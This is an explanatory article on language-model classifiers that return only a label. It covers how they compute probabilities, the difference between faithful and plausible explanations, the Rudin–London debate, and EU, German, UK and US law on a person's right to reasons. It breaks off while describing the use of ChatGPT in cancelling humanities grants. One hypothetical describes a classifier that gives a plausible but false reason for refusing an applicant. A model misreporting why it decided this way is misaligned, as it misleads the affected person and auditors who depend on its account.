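# Language-model classifiers that return only a label, and when their decisions need reasons

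## What a classifier that returns only a label leaves out

A label-only classifier is a language model that sorts text into categories and returns only the category, sometimes with a score. Language models learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and this training also lets them judge whether a message is abusive or whether a CV fits a job. Label-only classifiers are widely used in spam filtering and content moderation. Guard models, which screen the messages people send to other AI systems and those systems' replies, often work this way too.

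In 2026 two companies released products that return only a label. In September TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that cannot write text. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), described it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as a component that takes in unstructured material and returns a decision that other software can use directly. A month later OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a similar service for questions with a bounded set of answers.

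A person affected by such a decision gets a label and perhaps a percentage. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *J-Miner* that classifiers trained for a single task leave what they learn about it implicit in their internal computations. An obvious remedy is to have the model write out its reasons, but these might make the label more accurate without truly describing how the model reached it. Even a true account might not help someone who wants to challenge the decision.

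### Three ways to produce a label

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its hidden states, before it converts those into words. In the oldest of the usual designs, the developer attaches a classification head, a small network that computes a score for each category directly from the hidden states, without generating any words. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) describes a head with three layers, the last of which has two outputs, one per class. The developer needs access to the hidden states, so the method works only with models whose internals are open. Each head also fits only one task, and *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new task usually requires more training. Some newer heads are more flexible. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) takes the category names as input along with the text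 and scores each category with the same small network.

A second design leaves the model unchanged but restricts which answers count. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they compute a score for every token in their vocabulary. The operator lists the permitted labels in the prompt, runs the model once, and reads the scores of the tokens that stand for those labels. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which supplies a sentence and a set of topics and ends "Return only the topic." *Koa-decision* (2026) adds special tokens to the vocabulary to stand for the categories and reshuffles the pairings during training, so that the model has to read the categories again each time.

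Jev looks much like this from outside, since the user declares the options and gets a probability for each, but TypeSafe has not shown Jev's architecture to the researchers who have tested it. The output can be very short. In *Release*, a note on a plug-in for OpenAI's service, Willison (2026) asked whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals, and the complete reply was a question type, a name and a probability of 0.0.

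In the remaining design, the model writes ordinary text that ends in a label, and a program searches the text for that label. The text may include a chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. *JevVibe* (2026) notes two practical drawbacks: the operator needs an extra step to parse the reply, and the reply sometimes contains no valid answer. If the operator keeps only the label, the person whose case was decided gets no more explanation than they would with a classification head.

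### From scores to a percentage

Where exactly one label can apply, the first two designs usually share their final step. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $z_k$ is the score of label $k$, and there are $K$ permitted labels, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the score for "yes" is 2.0 and the score for "no" is 1.0. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ is about 2.72. Their sum is 10.11, and 7.39 divided by 10.11 is 0.73, so the classifier returns "yes" with a probability of 73%.

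The probability already leaves out a good deal. With two labels, it depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%. When the labels are tokens, as in the *BTZSC* (2026) version of the formula, the sum includes only the permitted tokens. A model that gave "yes" 7.3% of its probability, "no" 2.7%, and tokens outside the list the other 90% would also come out at 73%. The formula can't show that neither answer fits. Du and colleagues tested something similar on medical questions by replacing the correct option with "none of the above", and most of the models they examined were poor at noticing that the correct option was gone. Almeida's claim that Jev cannot hallucinate is true in the narrow sense that every answer comes from the permitted list, but a permitted answer can still be wrong.

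Some services add a separate confidence score. Jev's score is the highest label probability on a different scale, so it adds no information to that probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula, which subtracts $1/K$ from the highest probability and divides the result by $1 - 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. With two labels and a top probability of 73%, the confidence is 46%.

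### One percentage, two causes

Suppose a city fund pays overdue rent for tenants who have lost work. It covers anyone who lost a job in the past six months and whose household income is now below $2,000 a month. A classifier reads each application and outputs only whether the fund should refuse it.

Ana lost her job in March but attached a payslip from February by mistake, and the classifier treats the $2,600 on it as her current income. Ben meets both conditions and sent the right papers. He wrote his letter from an advice centre's template, which many of the refused applications in the classifier's training data also happened to use. Both applications score 2.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no", so Ana and Ben each get a refusal at 73%.

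Ana and Ben need different remedies. A current payslip would lower Ana's score for refusal. A payslip wouldn't help Ben, who would have to rewrite his letter or, better, get the fund to stop using a classifier that responds to templates. Neither can tell from the percentage which situation they are in.

If the classifier is well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 applications that score 73% for refusal should be refused, and the fund might sensibly send everything below 90% to a human reviewer. But calibration describes a large batch of applications, so the percentage doesn't help the reviewer know what to look for in Ana's.

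The cause may lie outside the application. Du and colleagues gave models the same medical questions with the options relabelled, reordered, or asked about separately. The accuracy of Jev's newer version changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, but an average of 5.7% of its answers changed. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the average was 10.7%. A patient would not notice if their answer changed because option C had become option A.

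Small effects of an applicant's name on a score are more troubling, and they are hidden in the same way. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had Jev score 572 CVs from 0 to 100 and then added one line to each, either a name or a stated demographic attribute. Asian names lowered the score by 0.11 points on average relative to White names, while an explicit statement of Asian ethnicity made almost no difference. The researchers could find so small an effect only because they scored hundreds of CVs many times, which an applicant who sees a single result cannot do.

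### What a person can dispute

A person can contest a decision by challenging a fact, a rule, or the way somebody applied the rule, or by pointing out something that nobody considered. How much of this they can do depends on what information they receive with the outcome.

A decision tree is a fixed series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. A small one for the rent fund might have two questions: whether the tenant lost a job in the past six months, and then whether the household's income is below $2,000 a month. A "no" to either leads to refusal, and two "yes" answers lead to payment. Ana's path is "yes, no, refuse", and she can see immediately that the second answer is wrong. Ben gets his money because the tree has no question about templates.

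The tree, too, leaves out how the fund arrived at each answer. Suppose Carla receives $1,500 a month in benefits and got $6,000 in severance pay when she lost her job. If the fund spreads the severance over six months, her monthly income is $2,500 and she fails the second question. If it leaves the severance out, she passes. The path shows only "no". An official who writes a ruling would have to state that severance counts as income, and preferably say why, and Carla could then dispute this.

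| What the person wants to dispute | Label and score | Path through the tree | Written ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | No finding to correct | The wrong answer to a particular question | The finding, and the evidence the official cites for it |
| A rule | Only the published rules, with no sign that the classifier follows them | The question or the cut-off | The rule as the official states it |
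| The application of the rule | Nothing | Only a step that has its own question | The official's argument that the facts fall under the rule |
| A missing consideration | Nothing, since an omitted point and a rejected one look alike | The lack of any branch for it | The official's silence on a point the person raised |

With only the information in the first column, Ana can still appeal if the fund's rules are public and a human reviewer starts afresh. She can send everything again and argue that she qualifies, but she cannot show where the first decision went wrong, and a reviewer who sees only "refuse, 73%" can check little except the outcome. A fresh review settles Ben's own case but leaves the template problem in place for the next applicant.

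### How a decision is reached and how it is defended

The reasons in a written ruling may not be the ones that led the official to the decision. The official may have disliked an application from the first page and found the grounds later. Legal theory distinguishes the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an answer, from the context of justification, which is how they defend it (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, citing a textbook by Steven Burton). Lawyers can still work with a ruling because whether its facts and rules support the outcome doesn't depend on what the official was thinking.

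The same separation applies to language models. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the model refused Ben because his letter resembled a template, but when he asks why, it replies that his papers did not establish his income. That reply is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful reply would cite the resemblance to a template, which most people would find an absurd ground for refusal. Readers judge plausibility from the text alone, so they could not tell that the first reply was unfaithful by reading it.

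A post-hoc explanation is one that the model or another method produces after the decision. The term refers only to timing. Such an explanation can be faithful, and reasoning that a model writes before its answer can still omit factors that influenced the answer.

A justification, meaning facts and rules that support a decision, is different from a faithful explanation of what led the classifier to it. If Ben had earned $3,000 a month, the fund could have justified refusing him even though the classifier had responded only to his template. An appeal panel deciding whether the fund owes Ben money needs a sound justification and can manage without a faithful explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier penalises people who seek advice needs the faithful explanation, and a justification would only distract from it.

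On large platforms, the model that explains a decision may not be the one that made it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which small, fast models check most posts and large language models help with review and appeals, where they draft explanations based on the platform's policy. Such an explanation can be an excellent justification for removing a post, but nothing in the process ensures that it describes how the first model reached its decision.

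Qian and colleagues aim for justification by instructing models to state a conclusion first and then defend it, as lawyers do in a brief. They warn that a well-structured defence may make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Why operators still choose bare labels

Classifiers usually return only a label to save time and money. A model can return any label in a single pass, but writing text takes another pass for every token. According to Kath and colleagues, checking every post with a large reasoning model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform.

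Ul Haq and colleagues measured the difference on 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Jev and two general models from OpenAI rated each CV on the same seven criteria, and a fixed formula combined the ratings into a score. The last column below is the chance that the model scores a suitable CV above an unsuitable one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Median seconds per call | Cost per 1,000 calls | Suitable CV ranked higher |
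|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.30 | $0.14 | 0.632 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9.91 | $0.73 | 0.647 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.17 | $9.32 | 0.636 |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. None of the three models is impressive at the task, but the table gives an operator little reason to pay for the slower ones. Jev was also more consistent. Across seven identical runs on another set of CVs, an average of 2.9% of the places on its shortlists went to different candidates, compared with 29.6% for GPT-6 Luna. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a wider gap in cost when models graded work against a rubric. GPT-6 Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev and took 859 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for Jev. The two kinds of model tended to make mistakes on the same items.

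Jev's price advantage is less secure than these figures suggest. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats seven political science studies. On three of its tasks, Jev cost 1.2 to 2.7 cents per 1,000 decisions, and GPT-6 Luna cost 1.2 to 1.8 cents at OpenAI's cheaper batch rate. Luna took about a second per decision, compared with ten seconds in the CV study, so it probably wrote very little before it answered. Much of Jev's saving seems to come from generating little text, which a general model can also do.

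Accuracy is the other attraction, partly because an operator with an answer key can measure it by counting matches. On four yes-or-no tasks in law, medicine and finance, Qian and colleagues found that four mid-sized open models got 80.9% right when they answered directly and 78.6% when they reasoned step by step first. There is no answer key for the quality of an explanation, so to score explanations automatically, the researchers had to rely on surface signs, such as a separate conclusion, specialist terms, and phrases like "based on". They classify some of these signs as faithfulness, but a phrase like "based on" cannot show that the evidence after it influenced the model's decision. They also acknowledge that a response can score well and still contain factual errors.

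## Which decisions need reasons, in argument and in law

A classifier's speed and low cost matter a lot when all anyone needs is the right answer, but they matter less when a wrong answer can lead to someone losing their home or delay treatment for cancer. Two arguments from around 2019, before language models were widely used, still represent the main positions on whether accuracy can be enough in such cases.

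### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models whenever a decision has serious consequences. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to see how its parts combine into a result, as they can with the rent fund's two-question tree. A black box is a model that nobody can follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Every language-model classifier is too complicated to follow, and many are also secret.

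Rudin would not accept an explanation added to a black box. The explanations Rudin has in mind are simpler models that imitate the original, and researchers judge them by fidelity, the share of cases in which the imitation gives the same label. If fidelity were perfect, the operator could discard the black box and use the imitation. At 90% fidelity, the imitation gives a different label in a tenth of cases, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is one of them.

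An imitation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple statistical model of the scores that included race as an input, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race, so a model that uses race can match the output of one that does not. COMPAS may or may not treat people fairly, but ProPublica's model could not show how COMPAS computes a score.

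Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models make more mistakes, at least for tables with meaningful columns. Many developers accept black boxes because they believe it. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check an age and a number of offences in a minute, but COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance that a form contains at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or nearly three in four.

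A black box's output is also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current charge into account, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a caseworker who sees "refuse, 73%" and knows that the tenant has just left hospital can't tell whether the classifier has already accounted for the hospital stay.

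Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

This argument is weaker for language-model classifiers, because they usually read letters, posts or CVs, which no list of three rules can do. But it still applies to part of their work. Once someone has taken the date of the job loss and the household income from Ana's papers, the two-question tree follows the fund's rules exactly, and using a language model instead would only make the decision harder to understand.

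### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not give up accuracy to get explanations. He was responding to a general demand for explainable medical AI, not to Rudin directly.

London first points out that doctors know little about why treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still can't say with confidence why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also acted on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that it didn't. Researchers who gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at risk of lung cancer stopped their trial early because cancer and death were more common in that group than among the controls.

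Doctors' decisions are also hard to inspect. Like officials, doctors can give reasons afterwards that did not lead them to the decision. If interpretability means only giving reasons of this kind, London does not think it justifies choosing a less accurate model.

London would instead limit each model to tasks on which researchers have shown it to be accurate. Researchers would test the model on data from several settings, compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep auditing it once doctors use it. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence of some offsetting benefit.

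In one much-discussed case, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Those patients survived more often because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who needed care least, patients could have died. Caruana's team therefore preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and change.

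London replies that the ranking correctly forecast deaths under existing care, and that the danger lay in using it to predict who would die without treatment. That seems right, but somebody has to notice the mismatch first, and a visible weight for asthma makes this much easier. Rudin gives a similar case, in which a network that read X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable", which the X-ray machine printed on the image. Tests at other hospitals might expose this reliance, but only if their machines label images differently.

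Later writers on medicine have taken positions in between. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that post hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argues that they can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

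Rudin and London disagree less than they first appear to, because Rudin's proposed ban applies only where an interpretable model is equally accurate, and London mainly objects to losing accuracy. They differ over how often people must choose between accuracy and interpretability, and over how much an interpretable model helps when they don't have to choose. Both assume that someone can measure accuracy, which is the harder problem for many of the decisions language models now make.

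### Four conditions that favour intermediate steps

In medicine, later evidence often shows whether a model was right. A biopsy, for example, can reveal whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour. No such test can show whether Carla's severance pay should have counted as income, because that depends on what the fund's rule means.

The two arguments together suggest four conditions that strengthen the case for intermediate steps, meaning findings, sub-answers or written reasoning between the input and the final label:

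- **Someone is entitled to object.** A right of appeal is worth little if the person has no finding or argument to dispute.
- **The rule has several parts.** One label merges the answers to separate questions, so a mistake about income looks the same as a mistake about dates.
- **No later outcome reveals errors.** Operators then can't rely on a record of past accuracy, and have to check how the classifier reached its decisions.
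- **The loss is serious or hard to reverse.** This justifies the extra time and money, and it makes a later correction a poor substitute for getting the decision right.

| Decision | Entitled to object | Several parts | Errors stay hidden | Serious loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Credit | Often | Sometimes | Yes, for refusals | Often |
| Welfare benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
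| Hiring | In some cases | Yes, loosely | Yes, for rejections | Often |
| Exam marking | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Diagnosis | Not in the same sense | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

Spam filtering is the best case for returning only a label. Users find misplaced messages in the spam folder and move them back, which also gives the operator a count of errors. The count misses messages that nobody looks for, but usually little depends on them. Giving reasons could also do harm by telling spammers which words to avoid. Rudin is generally unpersuaded by this objection, arguing that a well-designed system should reward people for changing what it measures. That works for credit, where paying off debts makes someone a safer borrower, but not for spam, where rewriting a fraudulent offer only improves its chance of getting through.

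London's approach is harder to apply to credit than it first appears, because lenders see whether borrowers repay only when they approve the loan. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers default. The lender knows that 5% of the people it approved defaulted, but it doesn't know how many of the 400 it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a random sample of them. Without that sample, it has no evidence about whether the refused applicants, who are the most likely to appeal, would have repaid.

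Employers also never see how rejected candidates would have performed, and their standards are vaguer. "Relevant experience" might mean the same job title to one manager and the same skills to another, and a label doesn't show which meaning the classifier used. The case for intermediate steps is weaker when a label only sets the order in which a recruiter reads CVs, provided that the recruiter reads them all.

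Decisions about welfare benefits meet all four conditions. Legislators usually write eligibility as a set of tests, claimants can appeal, and a family that loses its rent money may be homeless before anyone corrects the mistake. If a claimant gives up after a wrongful refusal, the error is not counted. Accuracy can't settle whether these decisions need reasons, because the correct answer is whatever the rules require on the true facts. To measure accuracy, someone has to apply the rules to each case, which produces most of the steps that the classifier left out.

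In exam marking, the reasons can be very short. A student who fails with 48 points out of 100 needs only the marks for each question and the published marking scheme to discover, for example, that the marker overlooked the second page. The stakes also vary, from a weekly quiz to a medical licence.

Diagnosis is a mixed case. A wrong diagnosis can do very serious harm, which on Rudin's view would be enough to call for a readable model. But patients seldom want to dispute a diagnosis as they would a refusal. They want it to be right, and biopsies and later scans often show whether it was. A well-tested model that returns only a label can therefore be better than a less accurate one that gives reasons. The case for reasons is stronger where treatment changes the outcome, as it did for the asthma patients, because the outcome then no longer shows what the model got wrong.

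### The explanation that EU law requires

EU data protection law depends less on the form of the rule than on the decision's effect on the person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract makes the processing necessary or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

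Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly answered this question in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information, and the court enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

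*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision. A language model's plausible paragraph about why someone might be a poor credit risk doesn't meet this standard unless it also accurately describes how the model reached its decision. Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, which a later section covers, therefore have direct legal importance.

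The Court also held that handing over an algorithm is not enough. A court in Vienna had wanted the customer to receive the processed data and the formula behind the score, among other things, according to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. But most people can't work out from a complex formula why a phone company turned them away. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, and found abstract explanations and general principles insufficient, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen. The problem is extreme with a language model, whose "formula" consists of billions of numbers. Publishing the prompt would help a little more, because it contains the operator's instructions, but would not show what the model did with the customer's data.

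Instead, the judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. An operator can find this out from a label-only classifier by running it again on a changed version of the input, called a counterfactual. The rent fund, if it were in Europe, could replace the $2,600 in Ana's application with $1,900 and see whether the refusal disappears. A few more runs would locate the income at which the label changes. Ana would then learn that the classifier had treated her old pay as current income.

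Two months later, a German regional court applied a related idea when it ordered a credit-scoring company to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it (LG Bayreuth, 2025). Where several similar items make no difference individually, the company must group them and report the score without the whole group. Suppose a customer has three late payments and a score of 70. Removing any one of them might leave the score at 70, while removing all three raises it to 85. Without the grouping rule, the company could truthfully report that no single late payment had affected the score.

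When the input is a set of documents, removing something can give a very different answer from changing it. If the fund deletes Ana's payslip, the classifier may still refuse her, this time because she has not shown any income. Ben's case is harder because changing his income or dates won't reveal that the classifier reacted to a template. The fund would have to suspect the wording of his letter before testing it. Lawyers could also argue about whether borrowed phrases count as his personal data. Rudin doubts for other reasons that counterfactuals are enough in high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and it doesn't account for circumstances that the model had no information about.

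Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. When they do, the Court requires them to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically exclude explanations that would reveal a secret.

### Credit scores in Germany

In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided how these rules apply to SCHUFA, a credit bureau that sends companies scores for how likely people are to pay. As Hubrig (2026) writes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, refused customers had long been sent back and forth between banks, which blamed SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA, which said the decision was the bank's. The EU Court had weakened SCHUFA's defence in 2023 by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if it largely determines whether the customer gets a contract.

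Four people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. It sent them letters listing the data it held, the scores it had passed on in the past year, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as previous payment defaults or length of credit history. A higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide more. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden court's judgments and sent the cases back so that the court can establish whether each score decided the outcome.

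SCHUFA won the appeals, but the court rejected much of its argument. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the full reasons. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) adds that the letters would not be sufficient in such a case, although the Dresden court still has to decide exactly what more SCHUFA must provide. A classifier that returns only "refuse, 73%" provides far less information than those letters did.

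The judges also made the right easier to use. A customer usually can't prove what happened inside a bank, so they only need to show that the bank received the score and refused them at around the same time. Under what Hubrig calls the rule of lightning and thunder, the court then presumes that the score was decisive.

Hubrig's main criticism is that nobody gets the fuller explanation until the score has harmed them. The judges even questioned whether the GDPR right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which the bureau calculates only for consumers themselves. For someone like Ana the delay makes little difference, since she has nothing to contest until the fund refuses her. It matters more for faults like the one that hurt Ben. A consumer group that suspects a scorer of penalising harmless behaviour would have to wait for people to be harmed, and would then learn about the scorer one case at a time.

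A new German rule on scoring that took effect on 20 November 2026 may change some of this. A February draft would have banned using address data without exception, a provision that the industry association Bitkom (2026) specifically criticized. Banning an input can protect people who would never think to ask for an explanation. With language models, though, the operator has to remove the address from every letter and attachment before giving them to the model.

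### Human review in the Netherlands and the UK

A person subject to an automated decision may lack human review as well as reasons. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported a clear example in October 2026. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they had no access to their accounts.

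The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, so there is no final ruling. The board's account does not describe the system as a language model, and a much simpler program could do the same thing. Under Article 22, a company can give a driver a clear reason, such as "Your ratings are too low", and still act unlawfully because no person was involved in the decision.

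Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required organisations that make significant decisions solely by automated means to give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these duties do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI's advice strongly influences the outcome. An applicant refused by an official who read the file and then followed the classifier may therefore have fewer rights than one refused automatically.

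Huq looks to an older principle of British public law to fill the gap: officials must take reasonable steps to learn what they need to know before they decide. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a minister ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools, partly because teachers had threatened not to help select pupils for them. The House of Lords ruled against the minister because he had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers. Huq argues that officials who rely heavily on an AI system must likewise ask whether it is reliable and suitable for the task.

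The duty is not very demanding, because judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig would like stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights, while Huq believes the existing test is flexible enough to cover such cases. Either way, the duty is closer to London's view than to Rudin's. An authority might satisfy it with good evidence that a label-only classifier is accurate for the decision at hand, even if the applicant receives no account of their own case. The next section covers the dispute over cancelled US humanities grants and how a court treated officials who had used a yes-or-no classifier.

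### The AI Act, online platforms and US lenders

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to closing the gap that Huq describes. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated. The right covers many systems that assess credit, benefit claims, job applications and exams, but not diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

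It is less certain when people can start using Article 86. The EU amended the Act in June 2026, delaying the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing industry federation, describes a delay to the provisions for high-risk systems and does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the technical requirements. If the delay covers only the chapter with those requirements, people have had the right since August 2026. But that chapter also contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so companies could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

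The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to provide a statement of reasons when they remove a user's post for being illegal or breaking their terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, identify the rule applied, explain why the post breaks it and disclose any use of automation. A label such as "harassment" can at best identify the rule. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive commercial content sent in large volumes, which includes much of what people call spam. Online platforms also can't leave complaints about removals entirely to automated systems.

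US credit law takes a different approach, which predates machine learning. Regulation B, issued under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific main reasons for the refusal, and it expressly rejects "you did not reach the qualifying score" as a reason. The official commentary requires lenders to name factors they actually considered or scored. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse lenders from giving these reasons, but the duty comes from the regulation and doesn't depend on that guidance.

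Lenders that use a points system can calculate the reasons for a refusal. One method in the commentary is to find the factor on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average among people who only just qualified. If those people averaged 40 points for income and 35 for payment history, and the applicant got 38 and 15, the lender should report payment history. A language model that reads a whole application and returns one score has no separate points to compare, so the lender needs another way to find out what lowered the score. The American notice also requires less detail than the European explanation. The lender has to name the factor, but does not have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

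### What people are owed in each case

The table's last column concerns what the person receives. An operator may still be able to use a label-only classifier if the operator gets the missing information another way, such as by rerunning the classifier on changed inputs or having an official make the findings.

| Decision | What the person is owed | Could a bare label meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | In practice, a way to recover the message | Yes |
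| Removal of a post in the EU | By law, the facts, the rule, why the post breaks it, and whether the platform used automation | No, it can at most name the rule |
| Automated credit refusal in the EU | By law, an account of which data the company used and how, with human review on request | No |
| Credit refusal in the US | By law, the specific main reasons | No, the regulation rejects a low score as a reason |
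| Refusal of welfare benefits | On the four conditions, a finding on each part of the rule; in the EU, GDPR rights if the decision is fully automated | No |
| Rejection of a job applicant | On the four conditions, the criteria the applicant failed; in the EU, GDPR rights if the decision is fully automated | No, though a label may be enough to set the reading order |
| Exam marking | On the four conditions, marks for each question or criterion | Only for tests with little at stake |
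| Diagnosis | On London's argument, proof that the model is accurate for that use | Yes, if doctors can check the results later |
| Fully automated decision in the UK | By law, information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | No |
| Decision by a UK official who relies on AI advice | On Huq's argument, an official who has checked that the system is suitable and reliable | Possibly, if the authority has tested the classifier |

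## The cancelled humanities grants, a yes-or-no classifier in court

In spring 2025 a US official asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the same yes-or-no question about one humanities grant after another. The government used the answers to help decide which grants to cancel, and in early April it cancelled more than 1,400, worth over $100 million. Federal judge Colleen McMahon's ruling on the lawsuits that followed, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

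The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to fund scholarship, archives, museums and public programmes. Experts and staff assess each application, a council of mostly private citizens makes a recommendation, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of grants being cancelled, in cases where the recipient had failed to comply with the grant's terms.

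In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI and related topics. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities projects. Fox first searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable".

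### The prompt

Fox gave ChatGPT each project's short description from the NEH spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to reply in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then adding a brief explanation, so it was slightly more than a label-only classifier.

The words "at all" made Fox's question very broad, since a book attacking diversity programmes relates to DEI as much as one defending them. One of the president's orders had told agencies to identify recipients funded to provide or advance DEI programmes, which is a much narrower category.

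Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. When asked under oath how he himself had determined what was a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". That standard excludes very little, because most projects in history or literature focus on some culture. Without a definition, ChatGPT could also apply different standards to a museum and a novel, and nobody reading the answers would know.

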